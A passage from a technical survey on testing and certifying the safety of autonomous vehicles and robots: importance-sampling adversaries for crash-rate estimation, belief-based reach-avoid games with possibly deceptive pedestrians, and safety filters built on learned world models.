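The predictor made finding a failure 198 times more efficient for the car and 3,100 times more efficient for the humanoid, but it made estimating the failure rate only 14 and 34 times more efficient. A search can test the most dangerous starting conditions until one fails, but an estimate has to cover all the conditions that contribute to the rate, including many that are only slightly dangerous. Uesato and colleagues proved that the best sampling frequency for a condition, relative to its normal frequency, is proportional to the square root of its failure probability. If one condition fails 100 times as often as another, its relative sampling frequency should be only ten times as high.

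The method assumes that weaker versions fail in ways related to the final version's failures. The predictor must rank conditions correctly by risk, but its overall level of risk can be wrong, because multiplying all its predictions by ten changes nothing. Suppose early versions of the racing car drive slowly and hit walls in narrow sections, while the final version drives fast and skids in long curves. The predictor would then rate long curves as safe, and the tests would rarely include them.

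Uesato and colleagues reduced this risk for the humanoid with a predictor that gives higher failure probabilities to postures unlike those in its training data. They also compared the estimates with 5 million ordinary runs for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. This comparison is good evidence for these two controllers, but it required the kind of testing that the method is meant to replace.

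### Removing the uneventful steps

Dense reinforcement learning, Feng and colleagues' 2023 method, trains an adversary that can act throughout a run. In their simulated highway traffic, a vehicle chooses one of 33 actions every tenth of a second: a left or right lane change, or one of 31 accelerations. Crashes are rare, and even when a run ends in a crash, most of the actions had nothing to do with it. Ordinary training adjusts the network for every action, so noise from the irrelevant ones hides the few useful adjustments.

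The method removes that noise in these steps:

1. For every recorded state, estimate the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second. This estimate, the criticality, errs on the high side.
2. Discard every state in which no crash threatens. A run without any critical state disappears entirely.
3. Join the remaining states as if they had followed one another directly.
4. Train on the shortened runs, so that the reward at the end passes straight back to the actions that mattered.

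In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the automated car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes from behind and caused the collision. Feng and colleagues' method removes the 28 uncritical steps between these events, so the cut-in comes right before the lane change in the training data. In that experiment, the method discarded 80.5% of runs entirely and 99.3% of all steps. The adversary trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained with the same algorithm on all the data made no progress. Feng and colleagues proved that removing the steps reduces noise without biasing the training. This holds only if the other vehicles' actions in the discarded states do not affect the outcome.

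The adversary used to estimate crash rates has a different reward, because causing crashes isn't enough for a good estimate. The reward is zero for a run without a crash and −w₁w₂ for a run with one, where w₁ is the run's weight under the adversary being trained and w₂ is its weight under the adversary that collected the data. The average reward is minus the mean square of the numbers that go into the estimate, so a higher average reward means a less noisy estimate. If the adversary rarely causes a crash that is fairly common in normal traffic, that crash has a large weight and therefore a large penalty.

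The penalty for neglecting a kind of crash works only if such crashes still occur in the data. The researchers therefore collected the data with a fixed adversary. When the adversary in training collected its own data instead, crashes became more frequent, which looked like progress, but the finished tests underestimated the car's crash rate. This happened because once an adversary stops causing one kind of crash, it is no longer penalized for neglecting it.

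The finished adversary intervenes very little. At a critical moment, a formula identifies the most dangerous vehicle and its most dangerous manoeuvre, and the network sets only the probability of that manoeuvre. Every other vehicle drives normally.

On a two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues tested until the 90% confidence interval extended no more than 30% to either side of the estimate. In ordinary traffic, reaching that precision takes about 30 crashes. The simulated car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million 400-metre runs, so ordinary testing needed 190 million runs. Testing in the adversary's traffic needed 91,000 runs, or 2,100 times fewer. The adversary made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent, but the weights varied so much that the estimate needed roughly 290 crashes instead of 30.

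Another 234 million ordinary tests gave the same crash rate, within the experiment's precision, and similar proportions of crash types and collision speeds. The method still worked for 25-kilometre trips, needing 1,800 runs instead of 1.7 million.

### A real car among virtual ones

For the physical tests, Feng and colleagues used a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on a 4-kilometre highway track at the American Center for Mobility and on the urban track at Mcity, both in Michigan. The tracks were empty, but a traffic simulator sent the car virtual vehicles, which it treated as real. The adversary controlled those vehicles, and any crash with them was simulated.

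The estimate reached the required precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. Feng and colleagues compare these numbers with 25 million and 21 million ordinary tests, a speed-up of more than 100,000 times. Nobody ran that many ordinary tests with the real car, so this comparison has no independent check like the one in simulation. If the numbers of ordinary tests come from the estimated crash rate, as in the calculation above, underestimating that rate would make the speed-up look larger.

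The tests also measure only part of the risk on real roads, because the researchers varied the road layout and the other vehicles' behaviour but left out conditions such as weather. As with the aircraft and trucks, the estimate is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities, because the weights carry any error in the traffic model into the estimate.

### A precise estimate of the wrong rate

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if q(x) is above zero for every run x that can happen in normal traffic and ends in a crash. Under this *support condition*, the adversary may make such a run rare but not impossible.

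Suppose a car crashes once in a million runs. Cut-ins cause 70% of the crashes, and sudden braking by the vehicle ahead causes 30%. The adversary produces cut-in crashes in 5% of its runs but never produces sudden braking, so the estimate settles at 0.7 crashes per million runs. If the crashes have equal weights, the apparent error after 190,000 runs is only 1%. Further runs reduce the apparent error, but the estimate stays at 0.7.

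Meeting the support condition isn't enough in practice. Suppose the same adversary now produces a sudden-braking crash once in 10 million runs, and each of these crashes has a weight of 3. The estimate is then correct on average, but 98% of studies with 190,000 runs would contain no such crash and would still give an estimate of about 0.7 per million, with a small apparent error. Most of the remaining studies would contain exactly one and give an estimate of about 16 per million.

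In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) analyzed a simple system with two ways to fail. They proved that if the samples concentrate on one of them, the estimate very probably settles near the probability of that failure alone, while the usual error measure remains small. In a two-dimensional test, a standard method that sampled around a single point gave an estimate about 50% too low, with a reported error below 5%. The method was accurate when it could sample around two points.

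One precaution is to include some runs in normal traffic. If these make up a tenth of all runs, and the weights take the whole mixture into account, no weight can exceed 10. Corso and colleagues note that this limits how noisy the estimate can get in the worst case. Including normal runs also satisfies the support condition, but they are unlikely to find the missing crashes. In the example, 19,000 normal runs would have only a 0.6% chance of including a sudden-braking crash. Corso and colleagues also train several adversaries at once to cover different kinds of failure.

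### When the tested car differs from the assumed one

Underestimates of this kind also occur in traffic simulations. The 2021 method of Feng and colleagues identifies critical situations using a surrogate, a simple driving model that stands in for the tested car. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied this method to a simulated car, with a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the car did. The estimated crash rate stayed below the true one. The surrogate avoided crashing in some situations where the tested car would crash, so the method did not direct the adversary to create them.

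Yang and colleagues therefore combined a normal, an aggressive and a cautious surrogate. They first gave all three equal influence. They then used a version of dense reinforcement learning to find out where the tested car behaved differently from the surrogates, and adjusted their shares to match. Each test was an overtaking manoeuvre of up to 20 seconds, described by more than 1,400 numbers. These are the average numbers of tests needed for the same 30% precision as above:

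| Tested car | Ordinary traffic | Equal shares | Adjusted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driving model | 123 million | 4.5 million | 2.8 million |
| Same model, other settings | 70 million | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 157 million | 5.7 million | 3.7 million |

With three surrogates, the estimates agreed with those from ordinary testing for all three cars. Learning the shares took another 35,000 to 49,000 tests. For the first car, which behaved exactly like the normal surrogate, the method correctly gave that surrogate a share of 95%.

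The convergence proof assumes that the surrogates together recognize every state from which the tested car could crash. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing diverse surrogates for this reason, but diversity doesn't guarantee coverage. A new car's software may have a fault that none of the surrogates has. Adjusting the shares can also reduce coverage, because the one surrogate that recognizes a rare kind of crash can end up with a very small share.

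### An upper bound on the crash rate

Arief and colleagues avoid unknowingly underestimating how often crashes happen by calculating an upper bound. They assume that if a combination of disturbances causes a crash, it will still cause one if any of them is made stronger. Under this assumption, one safe run proves that many others are safe. For example, if the vehicle ahead brakes at 3 m/s² and later at 2 m/s² without causing a crash, every run in which it brakes no harder either time must also be safe.

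Each safe run thus rules out a box of possible disturbances, and the method treats everything outside the boxes as a crash. This set includes all real crashes and some safe runs, so its probability can't be lower than the crash rate. The method then estimates that probability by importance sampling. It can do this reliably because the set has an explicit description, which the simulator's real crashes don't. An optimization program can use that description to find all the regions that matter, and the sampling can cover every one.

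The boxes have a jagged outline with so many corners that, in a car-following test, the program had to sample near 5,644 different points. Arief and colleagues replaced the outline with a neural network's smoother one, shifted until everything the network classifies as safe lies inside the boxes. This reduced the number of points to 42. A poorly trained network makes the bound looser but can't make it too low, apart from a small sampling error.

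In the car-following test, the vehicle ahead changed its throttle at random every four seconds for a minute. Checking whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million took about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds; ordinary simulation would have taken an estimated 3.7 months. In another test, where the true probability was known, the bound was up to 2.5 times that probability.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that stronger disturbances are always worse. This is plausible when the car is following a single vehicle, and plots of some of the disturbances supported it. The assumption can fail at an intersection, where another vehicle may hit the car if it speeds up a little but pass safely in front if it speeds up a lot. A safe run with the faster vehicle would then wrongly rule out the collision, and the bound could be too low.

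### Training on adversarial traffic

Adversarial traffic can also make the driving policy safer. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which alternately trains a driving policy and an adversary. A network trained on real traffic proposes several paths for another vehicle. ADV-0 scores each path by how much reward the driving policy would probably lose, and usually picks one with a large loss. It also trains the network to prefer such paths, with a penalty for straying too far from real traffic. ADV-0 does not use weights to correct for the changed traffic, because its purpose is to improve the policy rather than to estimate a crash rate.

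The researchers tested whether the gains hold in ordinary traffic by replaying recorded real traffic. They averaged the crash rates over six learning algorithms:

| Policy trained on | Recorded traffic | ADV-0's adversary | SAGE, another adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 37.4% | 33.9% |
| Rule-based adversary | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.2% |
| CAT, an earlier adversarial method | 18.3% | 33.2% | 30.7% |
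| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 26.3% |

Training with ADV-0 reduced crashes in recorded traffic by about a quarter. The policies also completed more of their routes, so the reduction didn't come just from overly cautious driving. The result against SAGE is also encouraging, because ADV-0 didn't use that adversary in training. In dangerous situations selected from real recordings, near misses fell from 85–90% of cases to 61–63%.

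The researchers also derived a lower bound on real-world performance, but it is probably too loose to be useful. The bound subtracts a penalty that grows with D, a measure of how far the adversary's traffic has moved from the original model. If γ is 0.99, the penalty is about 140√D times the largest possible long-run reward, so D would have to be below about 0.00005 for the penalty to be smaller than that reward.

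The experiments do not show how much adversarial training would help a car that is already very safe. Even the best policies crashed in about one run in six, roughly a million times as often per run as the simulated highway car that Feng and colleagues tested. At that rate, many crashes probably come from common mistakes that almost any extra practice could correct. If a car crashed only once in millions of runs, researchers would need importance sampling to detect a change of a quarter in its crash rate. They would also have to train a new adversary against the retrained car, as with the walking robots.

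## A car crossing paths with a person whose intentions are unknown

A traffic model gives the probabilities of other drivers' actions, which is enough to estimate a crash rate. A car that has to stay safe around one particular person faces another difficulty, because it doesn't know what that person intends or is able to do. If it guards against everything anyone could do, it may hardly move. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, let the car rule out unlikely behaviour as it watches the person move, and trained an adversary that tries to exploit this. (They are not the Hu and Zhang of the quadrotor study.)

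### Adding beliefs to the state

In the main example, a car drives along a road while someone crosses it, either on foot or on a Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter. A pedestrian's velocity across the road lies between −2 and 2 m/s and a Segway rider's between −8 and 0 m/s, where the sign gives the direction. After one second, a pedestrian can be anywhere on a strip 4 metres long. If the person could be either a pedestrian or a Segway rider, the strip is 10 metres long.

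The physical state consists of seven numbers, five for the car and two for the person's position. The car also keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each *type* of person it considers possible. Two probabilities cover whether the person is a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and nine cover where the person may be heading. These eleven probabilities raise the dimension to 18, far too many for a grid.

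The belief has to be part of the state because it affects what happens next. Suppose two cars are in the same position and face the same person, but one is 95% sure that the person is a pedestrian and the other only 50%. The two cars will drive differently, and a person trying to cause a collision has different opportunities against each. Hu and colleagues therefore combine position and belief into one state z = (x, b), which changes at each step as follows:

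x′ = f(x, u, d)

b′ = L(b, y)

Here d is the person's velocity, y is what the car observes of it, and L is the car's learning rule. Whenever the person moves, both halves of the state change.

### One belief update

After each observation, the car uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type. It multiplies each probability by how well the observed velocity fits that type, then rescales the results to add up to one. Hu and colleagues measure the fit with a normal distribution centred on the middle of the type's velocity range, which is 0 m/s for a pedestrian and −4 m/s for a Segway rider.

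Suppose the standard deviation is 2 m/s for both, the car starts undecided, and it observes a velocity of −1 m/s. That is half a standard deviation from the pedestrian's centre and one and a half from the rider's:

pedestrian: 0.5 × e^(−0.5²/2) = 0.441

Segway rider: 0.5 × e^(−1.5²/2) = 0.162

After rescaling, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. Further observations change the probability of a Segway rider like this:

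| Observations so far | Steady −1 m/s | Steady −2 m/s | Alternating −1 and −3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 27% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 5% | 50% | 27% |

A velocity of −2 m/s is equally far from both centres, so the car learns nothing from it.

### The inference hypothesis

The car uses its belief to limit the adversary. It sets aside every type whose probability is below a threshold ε, and the disturbance set D(z) contains only the velocities that the remaining types allow. Leaving out noise, the safety value then obeys

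V(z) = min{ g(x), max{ l(x), max over u, min over d in D(z), of V(F(z, u, d)) } }

This is the reach-avoid equation from the first section, with z in place of x and a disturbance set that now depends on the belief. F stands for the two updates above, and the target is a point further along the road.

The resulting guarantee relies on what Hu and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*, the assumption that the person's next action always fits at least one type to which the car already assigns a probability of ε or more. With ε = 0.2, if a person moves at a steady −1 m/s, the car's probability that they are riding a Segway drops below ε after two observations. From then on, the analysis covers only velocities between −2 and 2 m/s.

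The car restores a type as soon as its probability rises to ε again, and the analysis allows for this in advance. In the worked example, only a violation of the hypothesis can restore the Segway rider type, because no velocity between −2 and 2 m/s is evidence for a Segway rider. A rider can violate the hypothesis without malice, for example by setting off at 1 m/s and speeding up to 5 m/s after two observations. A smaller ε makes such cases rarer, and with ε = 0 the car always guards against every type.

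### Why an adversary would mislead the car

An adversary that obeys the hypothesis loses options whenever the car becomes sure of the adversary's type. In the table, an adversary that moves at a steady −1 m/s can no longer use any of the fast Segway velocities after two observations. If it instead moves at −2 m/s, or alternates between −1 and −3 m/s, both types stay above the threshold and the whole range from −8 to 2 m/s remains available. The equation needs no special term for this deception, because V(F(z, u, d)) includes the effect of each movement on the car's belief.

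The car can also act to find out whether the person is a pedestrian or a Segway rider. In one simulated run, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway velocities while the car approached for 4.4 seconds. The car then turned left, and the adversary responded by moving the person in the direction that a Segway rider can't go. In the worked example, a single observation of +1 m/s would lower the probability of a Segway rider from 50% to 5%. The car had now identified a pedestrian, who couldn't get back fast enough to block it, so it turned right and passed in front.

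*Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proves that hiding one's abilities can help in a simpler game. Two attackers try to reach a line before a defender catches them, and the defender knows only a lower limit on each attacker's top speed. The attackers at first move at exactly those limits, so the defender learns nothing more and has to guess whom to chase first. From certain starting positions, a wrong guess lets an extra attacker through, and a right guess gains the defender nothing. The attackers risk nothing by moving slowly, because they switch to full speed before it can worsen their outcome.

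### Five dimensions, solved exactly

For their first experiment, Hu and colleagues simplified the example until a grid could handle it. Three numbers describe the car, one gives the person's position along a fixed line, and one is the probability of a pedestrian. They computed four policies on the same grid:

- The *most-likely-type* policy acts as if the most probable type were certain.
- The *contingency* policy drops types below the threshold and guards against the rest, without planning for changes in the belief.
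- The *fully cautious* policy always guards against every type.
- The Deception Game policy solves the equation above with ε = 0.2.

Each policy drove the car in 1,000 runs in which the person followed the inference hypothesis, and in 1,000 more in which the person could also act like a type with a probability as low as 5%.

| Policy | Failures, hypothesis holds | Average time | Failures, hypothesis broken | Average time |
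|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Fully cautious | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

When the hypothesis held, the Deception Game policy was as safe as the fully cautious one and about a quarter faster. It failed in 33 runs when the hypothesis was false, compared with 37 for the contingency policy, so nearly all of its safety advantage over that simpler method depended on the hypothesis being true. The fully cautious policy never failed and took only about a second and a half longer.

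### Eighteen dimensions, learned by adversarial training

The full example needs an approximate solution, so Hu and colleagues trained the car and the person against each other with ISAACS, the algorithm used for the race car. Whenever the adversary chose a velocity outside D(z), the simulator moved it back inside. The researchers then ran each policy 1,000 times against each of four kinds of person. A run timed out if the car hadn't got past within 10 seconds.

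| Person | Most likely type: failed | Contingency: failed | Fully cautious: failed | Fully cautious: timed out | Deception Game: failed | Deception Game: timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive adversary, obeys the hypothesis | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 62.3% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Same adversary, free to break it | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 76.3% | 36.4% | 0% |
| Adversary trained without beliefs | 5.2% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 73.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
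| Person walking to a goal, with some noise | 10.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 49.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The Deception Game policy did best in three of the four rows. It failed in 5 of 1,000 runs around a person who only wanted to reach a goal, and it almost always got past the person. But its failure rate rose from 5.7% to 36.4% when the deceptive adversary no longer had to stay within the car's predictions.

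The fully cautious policy should have been the safest in every row. Its exact version in five dimensions had no failures, but the learned version in 18 dimensions failed in 22.3% of runs against the deceptive adversary and timed out in most of the others. Training didn't find a good controller for the whole range of behaviour the policy had to handle. Learning errors may not account for the entire difference, because the two experiments use different models of the car and the person, and some of the 18-dimensional runs may have started where no car could guarantee safety.

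The fully cautious car failed in 22.3% of runs against the restricted adversary but in only 8.1% when the same adversary had more options. The starting states can't explain this difference, because they were the same in every row. An ideal adversary would do at least as well with more options, but this one had trained against the Deception Game car. Neither version was therefore a best response to the fully cautious car, whose true worst-case failure rate is at least 22.3%.

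The adversary in the third row trained with the fully cautious car. Testing against it alone would have put the car's failure rate at 7.4%, a third of the rate against an adversary from another game. MAGICS and the ISAACS evader in the car chase showed the same weakness against unfamiliar adversaries. The 5.7% for the Deception Game policy may also be too low, since it was measured against an adversary that trained with the policy.

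### Two hundred dimensions and a pretrained predictor

Bayes' rule with a few named types is a simple way to predict people, but modern self-driving systems use large neural networks, which have no equation for the belief. In the last experiment, the learning rule was Motion Transformer, a network that Hu and colleagues trained in advance on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. From the last 1.1 seconds of a scene, it predicts 64 possible paths for another car, with a probability for each.

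The researchers converted each path into the acceleration and steering it would require. This gives three numbers per path, 192 in total, and the physical state adds eight. The adversary could deviate from any sufficiently probable prediction by up to 2 m/s² in acceleration and 0.1 radians in steering. Because the network makes new predictions at every step, the adversary learned to use small deviations to shift the predictions until they allowed it to intercept the car.

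The test took place at a single intersection. In the published examples, the Deception Game car got through safely, while a planner that relied on the latest predictions collided every time the other car was adversarial. The fully cautious car got through one of these encounters but swerved too hard and left the road in two others. When the other car replayed its recorded path, all three controllers got through.

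Hu and colleagues report no failure rates for this experiment, so it shows only that adversarial training can run with a predictor of this size. The 18-dimensional results suggest that a few successful runs are weak evidence of how often the car would fail against a stronger adversary, or against a driver who behaves in ways the predictor rates as unlikely.

### Restricting the adversary on purpose

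An engineer who rules out some disturbances as implausible enlarges the computed safe set, as a weak adversary does, and the added states are just as dangerous if those disturbances occur. Unlike the adversary's weakness, the engineer's assumption is written down and can be checked.

The restriction is still hard to do without, because the learned car that guarded against everything timed out in about half of its runs, even around an ordinary person. Restricting the adversary to plausible behaviour got the car moving, but the analysis then could not count the failures that implausible behaviour causes. Those failures appeared only because Hu and colleagues removed the restriction in a separate test.

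When a person acts against the car's hypothesis, the severity of the outcome depends on how quickly the car corrects its belief. In one run, the car started out 92% sure that the person wouldn't cross, and after six seconds the person suddenly reversed direction, contrary to the hypothesis. The Deception Game car corrected its belief in time and passed safely. From the same start, the most-likely-type and contingency policies collided, and the fully cautious car stopped and never got through. However, this was only one run, and the Deception Game policy failed in more than a third of such tests in the table.

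*Deception Game* drops types because they are improbable. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) instead keeps every state that is consistent with the actions and observations so far, however unlikely, so it needs no inference hypothesis. Its guarantee covers a fixed number of steps and requires a model that includes everything that can happen. With the two types above, a car using this approach would keep guarding against a Segway rider until it observed a velocity that no rider could have.

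### Certifying the car against one opponent

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, returned to the 18-dimensional car, now with the learned policy as the fallback in a safety filter. The aim was a statistical guarantee that holds even if the networks are inaccurate and the belief is sometimes wrong. The method draws N starting states from the learned safe set, simulates a run from each and counts the failures k. It then looks for a failure rate ε, unrelated to the belief threshold, that satisfies

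Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

The left side is the chance of observing k failures or fewer if the true failure rate were ε. If that chance is tiny, the true rate is almost certainly lower than ε. With 20,000 runs, 438 failures and β = 0.00001, the car is safe in at least 97.34% of runs.

Most of the failures happened because the person's actions fell outside the inferred disturbance set. This occurred in 475 runs, of which 338 (71%) failed. Of the other 19,525 runs, 100 (about 0.5%) failed. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the inference would be correct, and used the filter only where the classifier predicted it would be. This excluded about 5% of starting states, in which the car would have to hand over to a human driver or use a more cautious filter. In the remaining region, 107 of 20,000 runs failed, which raised the guaranteed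 safe rate to 99.21%. The inference was still wrong in 101 of the 107 failures.

Raising the minimum safety value for starting states from 0.1 to 0.7 had increased the guarantee to only 98.7%, so a large margin evidently helps less than knowing when the belief is reliable.

The guarantee holds for one fixed, learned adversary. Hu argues that less aggressive people should cause no more failures than this adversary did. That is reasonable, but the proof does not cover it. A better adversary could cause more failures, and could also mislead the car when it starts in a state that the classifier labels reliable.

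The method also assumes that the filter doesn't change how people behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses the case in which it does. Runs recorded with an old policy can't be used to certify a new one if people react to it differently. This paper's method therefore enlarges the safety distance to cover a bounded change in behaviour, plans a new policy with that distance, and repeats the process. Someone still has to supply the bound on how strongly people react.

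### Choosing how far people may stray from a model

Other researchers have measured the trade between caution and progress directly. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, gave a robot a control barrier function and a model that predicts how people move. They added a margin for prediction errors, either fixed or adjusted to the situation by a small neural network. The robot met one person head-on in 100 simulated runs, and crossed crowds in another 500:

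| Margin | Head-on: collisions | Head-on: goal reached | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adjusted | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

In the head-on test, more caution meant fewer collisions and less progress. In the crowd, the robot collided more and made less progress with the fixed margin than with the adjusted one, perhaps because a robot that hardly moves spends longer among people. The simulated crowd came from recordings made with no robot present, so nobody in it tried to exploit the robot's predictions.

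The paper's safety theorem adds little to these results. It guarantees safety at each step with probability 1 − γ, and the researchers link their chosen settings to γ = 0.99. Taken literally, this guarantees only a 1% probability of safety at each step. The low collision rates come from the experiments, not the theorem.

In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025), the robot searches for the most harmful sequence of human actions within a squared distance λ of what its human model predicts. The designer chooses λ. In simulation, a larger λ led to fewer collisions when people deviated from the model, but longer detours.

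In another experiment, 24 people built a Lego tower while a small drone circled the room. The drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often with this method than with a standard approximation of the same kind of game, and it completed at least as many laps. The study didn't vary λ with real people, so it doesn't show which value would suit them.

People may also change their behaviour because a car is cautious. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, point out that if a car always yields, pedestrians learn to step in front of it, and it stops making progress. They programmed a small passenger vehicle to yield only some of the time, with probabilities calculated from a game-theory model in which each side loses time by giving way and loses more by colliding. In the trial, 27 people each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle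 moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and a person on board could cut the power. When the vehicle and a pedestrian were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time.

The safety operator on board had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved all said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive if the car hadn't had one. A car that learned its types of pedestrian from ordinary crossings would probably have treated this behaviour as very unlikely, even though the presence of its own safety operator had prompted it.

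## Robots that plan inside a learned model of camera images

A robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end will spill them. Nobody has good equations for how a soft bag folds and its contents slide, and the robot's cameras can't see inside the bag. The earlier cases all relied on equations or a simulator for the machine's physics, even the car that used a neural network to predict another driver. For tasks like lifting the bag, researchers train a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen next, and run the safety analysis using its predictions.

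### From images to a safety value

A world model uses an encoder to compress the current camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z. The encoder learns this representation in training, and the numbers have no fixed physical meaning. A second network predicts the next latent state z′ from z and the control u. In the work described next, z has 544 numbers for a simulated car and 98,304 for the bag of sweets.

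In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built safety filters on such models. For the bag, they labelled by hand the recorded images that showed a spill. They then trained a small classifier to output a positive number for safe latent states and a negative one for failures. This number is the safety margin g(z).

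The labels only have to identify failures that have already happened. The safety value then shows when failure becomes unavoidable:

V(z) = min{ g(z), max over u, of the average of V(z′) }

In one simulated run, a robot arm knocked over two blocks. The classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks were down, but the safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

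Nakamura and colleagues trained the critic with the discounted equation from 2019, using the world model as the simulator. For the car, each simulated run started from a recorded image and ended after 25 steps, before the predictions could drift too far from the data.

The equation contains no adversary. If the model predicts a safety value of 0.5 with 90% probability and −1 with 10% probability, the average is 0.35 and the control counts as safe. The margin doesn't measure a distance, so the threshold has no physical unit, and the researchers set it by hand at 0.4 for the blocks and 0.3 for the bag.

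### A car, three blocks and a bag of Skittles

The car's true state has only three numbers, so the car test had an exact answer. The filter that worked from images wrongly rated 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A filter trained on the true state did about as well, with 1.1% and 0.8% respectively. Of 250 states from which an ideal controller could avoid the obstacle, the image-based controller succeeded from 240 and the one trained on the true state from 246.

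When the recordings contained no right turns, the filter became too cautious and rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. Leaving an escape maneuver out of the data therefore has the same effect as using a weak controller in the race car case. Leaving out a hazard is more dangerous and has the same effect as using a weak adversary.

In the block test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. The task policy toppled a red block in 36% of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20%, and the arm finished every run.

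For the hardware test, the researchers recorded 1,300 runs with a bag of Skittles, including 150 in which a person lifted the bag and spilled some. They then trained a deliberately bad task policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in 4 runs, and in three of those only one Skittle fell.

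The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognized the new bags as similar objects, but that the prediction network had no data on how they move.

### Predicting an escape that would not happen

A world model can also predict an outcome that is physically impossible. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a model whose training data never showed a simulated car entering a certain forbidden area. When the controls steered the car into that area, the model predicted that the car would suddenly reappear somewhere safe. A safety analysis that relies on this prediction wrongly classifies the states leading into the area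 as safe.

Researchers call such predictions hallucinations. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a large world model on 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds:

- The encoder misreads the scene. Shown an unfamiliar maze, for example, it may reproduce the walls of a maze from its training data.
- The prediction hardly depends on the control, so a filter can't tell a dangerous action from a harmless one.
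- A long prediction drifts into impossible events, such as a ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang attribute all three to situations that are rare in the data. They also developed warning signals that need no labels. One measures how much the predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. Across 9,000 held-out sequences, the signals rose with the actual prediction error. But those sequences came from the same 200 tasks, so they are weaker evidence about entirely new situations.

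*MEND* (2026) describes a way to locate the suspicious parts of a predicted scene and correct them during the prediction or save them for retraining.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues built a filter, UNISafe, that steers away from situations where the world model is unreliable. They train five to ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the same recordings. These networks usually agree where data is plentiful and disagree where it is scarce. If s is their disagreement about the latest step and ε the largest disagreement allowed, the new safety margin is

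min{ g(z), κ(ε − s) }

where κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier recognizes a failure or the disagreement exceeds ε. The fallback policy therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

The check has to cover the control as well as the predicted state, because a hallucinated state can look ordinary. Seo and colleagues tested this on a car whose 1,000 training runs contained no failures. When the check measured only how unusual the predicted state was, the filter classified 44% of unsafe states as safe. Applying the same kind of check to the current state and control together reduced this to 12%, and using the disagreement between networks reduced it to 5%.

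The researchers choose ε from held-out recordings so that most familiar steps stay below it. This limits false alarms but not the number of hallucinations that go undetected. When they raised ε by 0.3 in the car test, the filter rated 56% of unsafe states as safe.

In another car test, the benefit of the disagreement check depended on the data. With 1,000 careful runs and 50 random ones, the filter without the check rated 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. With 1,000 random runs instead of 50, the two filters were equally accurate.

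In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. A task policy that imitated demonstrations failed in 44% of runs. The filter without the disagreement check raised the failure rate to 51%, while UNISafe lowered it to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished.

On a real arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had fallen. It fell again in 82% of replays with the older filter and in 8% with UNISafe. They also made the robot stop and wait for a person if even the fallback policy's action causes too much disagreement. This is a sensible last resort for an arm at a table but not for an aircraft.

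UNISafe still averages over the predicted outcomes, so it can approve an action that usually works but sometimes fails. The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction, because they learn from the same recordings.

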